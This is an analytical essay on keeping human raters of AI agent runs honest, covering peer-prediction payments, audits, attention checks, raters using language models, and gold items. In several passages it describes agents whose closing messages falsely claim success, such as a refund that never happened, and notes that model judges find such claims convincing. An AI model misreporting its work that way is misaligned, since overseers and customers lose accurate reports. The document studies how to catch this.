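This shows only that such situations exist. If the free signal produces much less agreement than checking does, an employer can make checking pay better by raising the value of a point, as in the example with 8% admissions. An employer who knew exactly what pattern careful verdicts should follow might also distinguish raters who check from those who use the free signal, but that pattern would keep changing with new versions of the agent.

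### Audits with and without peer pay

Under every scheme the 2016 paper examined, auditing some verdicts and using peer prediction for the rest takes at least as many audits as using audits alone.

With plain audits, checking becomes worthwhile when the audit rate, *p*, times the extra reward that a careful verdict earns in an audit compared with copying, *G*, equals the cost of a check, *c*. Peer pay for the unaudited verdicts adds another term. If copying earns *L* more than checking on those verdicts, the audits have to make up for that as well:

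*p* × *G* = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *L*.

As long as *L* isn't negative, the required audit rate can't be lower than before.

The employer can use audits against copying in two ways, and *L* is slightly different in each. It can audit until copying is no longer an equilibrium, in which case *L* is what a lone checker loses by disagreeing with the copiers. Or it can audit until a team that checks earns more than a team that copies, in which case *L* is the copying team's peer score minus the checking team's. Neither version of *L* can be negative, because the theorem assumes that, with no audits and no cost of effort, copying is an equilibrium and pays at least as well as checking.

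In the example with 70% confident messages, suppose that the auditor is as accurate as a careful rater, the audit reward also subtracts chance agreement, and a check costs 0.02 points. Careful raters earn 0.27 points in an audit and copiers earn 0.17, so *G* is 0.10 and plain audits work at a rate of 20%. With peer pay, the employer would have to audit 68% of verdicts before a team of checkers earned more than a team of copiers, and 77% before a single rater in a team of copiers gained by checking.

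Smaller peer payments would lower these rates, but never below 20%. If the employer could rely on raters to start out careful and stay careful, peer pay would reward their checking and could reduce the need for audits. The theorem is stricter, since it requires that raters have no better-paid habit to drift towards.

Gao and colleagues show that the assumption holds for the schemes they examined, including both chance-corrected rules, when the free signal points to each verdict equally often. Raters could meet this condition by inventing a signal, such as approving every run with an even booking number and rejecting the rest. With two verdicts, this would earn them 0.5 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the highest average it can pay. Strangers are unlikely to settle on booking numbers without talking to each other. They could more plausibly settle on the agent's tone, because approving a confident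 message already looks like doing the job.

### What happened when people tried it

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction mechanism, reported in *Trick or Treat*. Participants played a repeated game with others in real time. According to the 2016 paper, which also has Gao as first author, the participants colluded on equilibria in which their reports revealed nothing useful. Shnayder and colleagues call the experiment compelling evidence that it matters which equilibrium people settle on. Players in a repeated game can learn what the others tend to do, and so can raters who work on the same queue for months.

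Other results are more favourable. In *Swissnoise*, Garcin and Faltings (2014) built an online polling platform to compare peer prediction with prediction markets, where people bet on an outcome. Peer prediction performed about as well and could handle a much broader range of questions, since a bet needs an outcome that somebody can eventually verify. This supports using peer prediction to gather opinions and forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that the payments would make someone read 180 turns of a transcript.

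Shnayder and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Faltings and others in which uninformative reporting didn't appear to be a problem. They note that participants had many possible answers, which makes it harder to coordinate on an uninformative one. Coordinating is much easier when raters can only choose "approve" or "reject".

Lehmann (2024) reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for encouraging honest answers and found limited and generally weak evidence for their effects. One reason is that most are too complex to explain to participants, and Lehmann suggests testing simple, intuitive ones instead. Raters who don't understand the subtraction for chance agreement may notice only that they earn more when they agree with each other, and then approve everything, which the subtraction was meant to discourage.

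### How many audits is a peer score worth?

In *Spot Check Equivalence*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the strongest defence of peer prediction, disputing the conclusion that it makes things worse. They measure a scheme by the audit rate that would motivate raters equally well. A scheme with a spot check equivalence of 0.5 motivates raters as well as auditing half of the items, and one with a score of 0 does no better than paying people at random. An employer can use this measure to compare the price of extra raters with the price of expert auditors.

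The calculation needs a measure of how well scores can motivate raters. One option is sensitivity, which is how much a rater's average score changes with a little more effort, divided by the standard deviation of the score. Another is how closely scores track the real quality of raters' work. Xu and colleagues prove that the two measures give the same equivalent audit rate when there are many raters and the scores follow bell curves. An employer can estimate sensitivity without ground truth by adding random errors to some raters' reports and measuring how far their scores fall.

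They then simulated 50 workers on tasks with four possible answers, using error rates from a real Mechanical Turk dataset. Five workers did each task, and each worker's pay depended on how many others they outscored. When all the workers put in 60% of full effort, correlated agreement was equivalent to auditing slightly less than 50% of the tasks, and output agreement was equivalent to auditing more than 60% of them.

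These impressive numbers come from simulated workers who differ from raters of agent runs in ways that favour peer prediction. The simulated workers always report honestly what they see. When they don't try, they choose among the four answers at random, so idle workers rarely agree with each other. The correct answers are also fairly evenly spread, with the most common being right for about 32% of the tasks. On such tasks, output agreement avoids its worst problem, which is that everyone can agree by giving the usual answer.

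The equivalent audit rate of peer scores was also lower when overall effort was low, because each worker's score came from comparison with careless colleagues. Peer prediction may therefore be better at maintaining effort in a careful team than at raising it in a careless one.

Xu and colleagues give several reasons why their results differ from the 2016 theorem. They pay workers by rank, which they consider a more efficient use of the money than adding up a separate payment for each item. They also object that the theorem holds the audit reward fixed, although an employer could audit less by paying more per audit. Their main objection is that the theorem assumes copying the free signal pays at least as well as checking. They argue that this in effect assumes peer prediction is worthless, so it is no surprise that adding it doesn't help.

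That is a fair description of the theorem, but Gao and colleagues do show that the assumption follows, for each scheme they examined, once raters share the right kind of signal and can observe it without effort. Whether real raters have such a signal is still disputed. Xu and colleagues accept that the criticism could be very strong, because signals that take little effort to observe exist in many real settings. For example, they say that people who label language models' answers find it much easier to judge how authoritative an answer sounds than whether it is true. The same is largely true of an agent's closing message. If several raters secretly consulted the same language model, its output would be another shared signal and would need a separate correction.

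Kong and Schoenebeck try to deal with low-effort signals by paying careful people for predicting what careless people will say. Their method assumes that someone who has done the work also knows how things look to someone who hasn't. That is plausible for agent runs, since a rater who has found the missing refund can easily guess that a colleague who read only the last message would approve. But someone who read only that message might make the same guess, so the employer would still have to establish who had read the record.

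Another approach is to choose whose verdicts raters are scored against. The 2016 paper describes a system by de Alfaro and others in which trusted evaluators check the students at the top of a hierarchy, and peer comparison motivates those below. If the top group has enough reason to be careful, so does each group beneath it, provided that all the students know their position in the hierarchy. An employer could audit a small group of raters heavily and score everyone else against them. In the example with 70% confident messages, a rater who knew that the other verdict came from the audited group would earn 0.27 by checking and 0.17 by copying. Checking would then be worthwhile if the rater valued the effort it took at less than 0.10 points, and the rater would no longer need to guess what the rest of the team was doing.

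## Raters who recognise the tests or use language models

Auditing a small group of raters and scoring everyone else against them works only if that group reads the records. But people who rate for a living have good reason to look for a faster way. They may learn to recognise the tests and read only those carefully, or ask a language model to judge the records for them.

### Passing a check and paying attention

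A typical attention check in an online survey asks which sports people play, but a long block of instructions tells them to ignore the question and type "I read the instructions" instead. In 2013 and 2014, psychologists gave several such checks to Mechanical Turk workers and university students, who all worked online without supervision.

| Type of check | Workers who passed | Students who passed |
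|---|---|---|
| Already familiar from other surveys | 95% | 39% |
| Newly written, in the same format | 96% | 26% |
| Newly written, with no long instructions or text box | 25.5% | 2.2% |

Many workers may have passed the first two checks because they recognised the format. But the students also did much worse on the last check, which suggests it was harder to notice, so the workers' drop doesn't show how many of them relied on recognition. The workers also seem to have read another question more closely than the students did. When the psychologists asked how much people would pay for a soda, changing the seller from a run-down shop to a fancy resort affected the workers' answers more than the students' (p = 0.038).

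This comparison can't show whether the checks made anyone more careful, because everybody got one. The Psychonomic Society's *High quality MTurk data* describes a better design by Peer and colleagues, who gave attention checks to two-thirds of their workers and none to the rest. Workers with high approval ratings gave good data without the checks. Passing one kind of check doesn't guarantee passing another. In an experiment reported by the British Psychological Society, students and Mechanical Turk workers were good at spotting repeated questionnaire items but generally worse at following an unusual request in the instructions.

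The early evidence doesn't support the idea that experienced workers pass the tests and neglect everything else. But it comes from short surveys done before workers could use a chatbot to do the work.

### How many workers use language models?

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising job. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) estimated the share at about 30%, and it fell by about half when researchers asked workers not to use the models and made copying harder.

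More recent figures vary enormously. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected people of using a language model if they copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted at least as many times as there were written questions, or admitted it. This applied to 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. Everyone had an approval rating above 98%, which evidently guarantees much less than it used to. (Xu and Malkin had no ground truth, and about 41% of the Mechanical Turk group had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.)

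Only 67.4% of the suspected users passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 90.9% of the others, although current models could answer it easily. Xu and Malkin think that some people used a model for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without reading them. The platform could also explain the difference, since their percentages imply that 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, where there were other signs of poor work. Still, a simple gold item may catch a careless rater even when the rater's language model could have answered it correctly.

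Speed was a poor clue to language model use. The suspected users took longer than the others, with a median of 607 seconds against 372, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Yet in a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed workers using language models listed unusually fast work as a sign. The survey covered 155 researchers, and the 44 were among the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers. The paper also cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used a model for open-ended questions.

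Xu and Malkin also disabled copy and paste for another 51 people on Mechanical Turk, but estimated that at least 27.5% still used a model. In the same group, 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to an open question. On Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero when they asked people not to use AI, but with only 50 people in each group, that could easily be chance.

None of these figures comes from raters of agent runs. Those raters may be more tempted to paste a 49,000-token record into a chatbot than a question about drones, but professional raters have a better-paid job to lose. Language model use is also harder to detect in a verdict than in a paragraph, because "approve" looks the same whether a person or a model chose it.

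### Reports from labelling companies

Press reports suggest the problem has reached the companies that train leading models, though they don't establish how common it is. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine into Scale AI, which hired contractors to help train Google's models. According to internal documents obtained by *Inc.*, contributors flooded one programme with gibberish, false information and GPT-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024. Former contractors alleged that many of these people were paid anyway. Scale AI disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The documents are evidence that Scale AI had a spam problem, but not that Google trained its models on the spam.

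A more recent report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), covers OpenAI's contractors, some of whom rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers. Three contractors described the ban on using AI, and two said that people had lost their jobs for breaking it. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, confirmed that it removes anyone it catches. Only one contractor, who was anonymous, said this happens "all the time". Another, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Neither a ban on AI nor a search for AI-sounding prose would catch this behaviour, although the account is unverified and comes from one person.

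Cox also obtained instructions for the people who review the contractors' work. Reviewers must not use AI-detection software, which is described there as unreliable. They also must not tell contractors why they suspect them, since this would make AI use easier to hide. The employer evidently expects contractors to adapt to its checks. But the secrecy also means that an honest contractor who writes like a chatbot can't answer the accusation.

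### Paying for what the model doesn't know

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, look for copied verdicts by changing the rule that subtracts chance agreement. The employer first gets a language model's verdict on each run, then sorts the runs into two piles, approved and rejected. Raters still earn a point for agreeing on a shared run, but the chance agreement subtracted from their score is now measured only on other runs in the same pile. The employer averages the results within each pile and weights the piles by size.

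If two raters copy the employer's model exactly, they approve every run in the pile the model approved and reject every run in the pile it rejected. They earn nothing, because they agree no more often on the shared run than they would on any other run in the same pile. Careful raters can still earn points, because they find some false claims among the runs the model approved and some true ones among those it rejected.

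Suppose that 7% of claims are false and that the model catches 30% of them while wrongly rejecting 5% of true claims. Careful raters catch 80% and also wrongly reject 5%. If their mistakes are unrelated to each other's and to the model's, the average scores are:

| | Chance correction across all runs | Chance correction within each pile |
|---|---|---|
| Two careful raters | 0.073 | 0.069 |
| One careful rater and one who copies the model | 0.024 | 0 |
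| Two raters who copy the model | 0.126 | 0 |

Under the original rule, two raters who copy a language model's answers earn more than two careful raters, even though the model misses most of the false claims. Sorting the runs first removes this advantage and costs the careful raters little.

#### What the method assumes

In practice, copiers won't earn exactly zero, because they may use a different model from the employer's, and even the same model can give different answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove two results. The stronger one covers every kind of cheating, but it requires that the answer from a copier's model add almost no information about the truth or other copiers' answers once the employer knows its own model's answer. This condition failed in their tests, where even two answers from the same model remained related after accounting for a third.

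The weaker result requires only that, after allowing for the employer's model, two careful people agree more strongly than two copiers, or than a careful person and a copier. This condition generally held when the employer and the copiers used the same model. But the result covers only what the paper calls naive strategies, in which a rater answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest. It doesn't cover a rater who reads the record, also asks a model, and rejects the claim if either their own reading or the model's answer casts doubt on it.

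Zhang and colleagues consider such mixtures complicated and unrealistic for crowd work. The mixtures seem ordinary for agent runs, where a rater might check a record and then ask a chatbot for a second opinion. Zhang and colleagues conclude that detecting arbitrary cheating may require checking a substantial amount of work against ground truth, so the employer may still need audits.

Both results also assume that all the questions are of a similar kind and that, given the correct answer, careful people's answers are independent of the model's, so they make the same mistake only by chance.

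#### Detecting simulated cheats

The experiments used two existing collections of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. In the other, people from Prolific had compared pairs of chatbot answers to 10,461 prompts on a five-point scale, with two ordinary raters and two experts per pair.

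Nobody knew which of the original raters had cheated, so Zhang and colleagues treated them all as honest and replaced some with simulated cheats. There were three kinds of cheat, each making up at most a fifth of the raters. One kind copied GPT-4, another chose labels at random, and the third gave the most common label 90% of the time. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen original rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat. The figures in brackets mark the bottom tenth of the simulated crowds.

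| Labels | Correlated agreement | With the model's answers taken into account |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.85 (0.81) |
| Offensive | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.91) |
| Toxic | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.91 (0.87) |
| Preferred answer | 0.70 (0.43) | 0.85 (0.77) |

The new score helped only slightly with the social media comments, but it helped a great deal with the preferences. In some crowds rating preferences, the ordinary score did worse than guessing because it ranked the copiers above the honest raters. Having the model's answers to half the questions was often enough for the employer to do better than ordinary correlated agreement. If the employer doesn't know which model the cheats use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score with each likely model and keeping the lowest.

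A score of 0.85 is useful for deciding whose work to audit, but it is a poor reason to dismiss someone, since a random cheat would outrank a random honest rater 15% of the time. The experiments show that the method can find fairly simple cheats, but not that paying people this way would make them read more carefully, because the real raters never saw these scores or earned money from them.

### When one message fools everyone

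The method assumes that mistakes are unrelated, which is doubtful for agents' reports. If an agent confidently but falsely announces a $686 refund, the announcement may persuade the rater, the rater's assistant and the employer's model for the same reason. Advani's language-model judges usually rated such claims less suspicious than honest admissions of failure.

Suppose the employer's model and the other rater both approve the false refund claim. In the example above, careful raters approve about 91% of the runs in the model's approved pile. A rater who also approves the claim therefore earns an average of 0.09 points on that run, while a rater who notices that the refund is missing loses 0.09. At $29 a point, roughly the rate needed to cover a $2 check, the first rater gains about $2.60 and the second loses the same amount for catching the most useful error.

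Raters can also adopt a language model's answers without meaning to cheat. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), an experiment with 410 annotators, people who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the model, it scored much higher than it did against labels from unassisted people. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels. The tasks were subjective, so the effect may be weaker when raters can check the answer against a record. But if an assistant's suggestion repeats a false claim from an agent's closing message and the rater adopts it, the agent will look more honest than it is.

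An employer could make use of the model's tendency to believe confident claims by showing it only the closing message. The model would then sort the runs by how convincing the message sounds, and raters who merely followed the message's tone would earn nothing. With the mix of admissions and confident claims in Advani's customer-service runs, careful raters would earn about 0.068 points, compared with 0.185 under the ordinary rule, while raters who followed the tone would earn zero instead of 0.146. There seems to be no published test of this, and raters could still coordinate on something else, such as the length of the run.

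A very good model causes the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people, the remaining agreement may no longer reflect the truth, and the method could reward shared mistakes. Even before models reach that point, their improvement leaves less for a careful rater to find. If the model in the example caught 95% of false claims and wrongly rejected only 1% of true ones, the careful raters' score would fall from 0.069 to 0.013. The employer would have to raise the value of a point from $29 to about $153 to make a $2 check worthwhile.

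With a model that good, a ban on assistants would make less sense for agent runs than for opinion surveys, because the employer wants to know whether the refund happened and doesn't need a specifically human opinion. The employer could show every rater the model's verdict and pay them for correcting it. But it shouldn't pay for a copied verdict, because it can get one directly from the model.

### Comparing gold scores with hidden audits

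Fresh gold items are a sensible precaution against gaming because, as Le and colleagues warned, repeat workers can learn the old ones. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, by Checco, Bates and Demartini, shows that colluding workers can exploit a small, reused set of gold items. But new content isn't enough if workers can still recognise the test by its format. The Mechanical Turk workers did just as well on a newly written attention check as on a familiar one, and failed much more often only when the check no longer looked like one.

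Gold items drawn from normal work should be harder to recognise. The only direct evidence is a small experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which ordinary-looking gold separated good and poor raters slightly better than obvious checks did, though the difference may be due to chance. False claims that earlier audits found in real work would make particularly good gold, because nobody has edited them, but they would be scarce, because most random audits turn up true claims.

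Running the gold items through popular language models beforehand would also help, because an employer could then include some false claims that the models approve and some true ones that they reject. A rater who repeatedly makes the same unusual mistakes as one of the models is probably copying it, though a confident message might have misled both independently.

The case for unannounced audits is mainly theoretical here. Gao and colleagues' analysis assumes that raters don't know which verdicts the employer will check, and Zhang and colleagues turn to ground-truth checks for the kinds of cheating their method can't handle. Neither group measured how raters behave under such audits.

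Audits also let an employer look for gaming directly. The sign to look for is that scores on gold items rise while the detection rate on secretly audited normal items does not. Raters can know that audits happen, as long as they can't tell which runs the employer will pick. The following invented results show why the employer should track false alarms as well:

| | False gold claims caught | False normal claims caught | True normal claims rejected |
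|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bonus | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| After, if raters check more carefully | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| After, if raters have learned the gold | 80% | 50% | 5% |
| After, if raters have become more suspicious | 80% | 80% | 30% |

The detection rate on normal work can stay flat even if nobody is gaming the test. Raters may be reading more carefully but lack the knowledge to spot the remaining errors, or a new version of the agent may make subtler false claims. An assistant could produce the same pattern if it detects planted errors better than natural ones, as one version of CriticGPT did. The employer can rule out some of these explanations by comparing gold and audited claims of the same type, such as missing refunds, and by offering the bonus to a randomly chosen half of the raters, so that a new version of the agent would affect both halves equally. Gold scores can also mislead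 in the other direction, because experienced raters who know the pass mark may do only enough to reach it.

The comparison also takes a lot of auditing. To tell a detection rate of 50% from one of 80%, an employer needs about 39 false claims from before the change and 39 from after, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a base rate of 7%, that means auditing about 560 random runs in each period, or more than 90 hours' work at ten minutes a run. An employer may be able to do this for a whole team, but hardly for each rater. On the telecom queue, where false claims are much rarer, the comparison would take more than 9,000 audits in each period.
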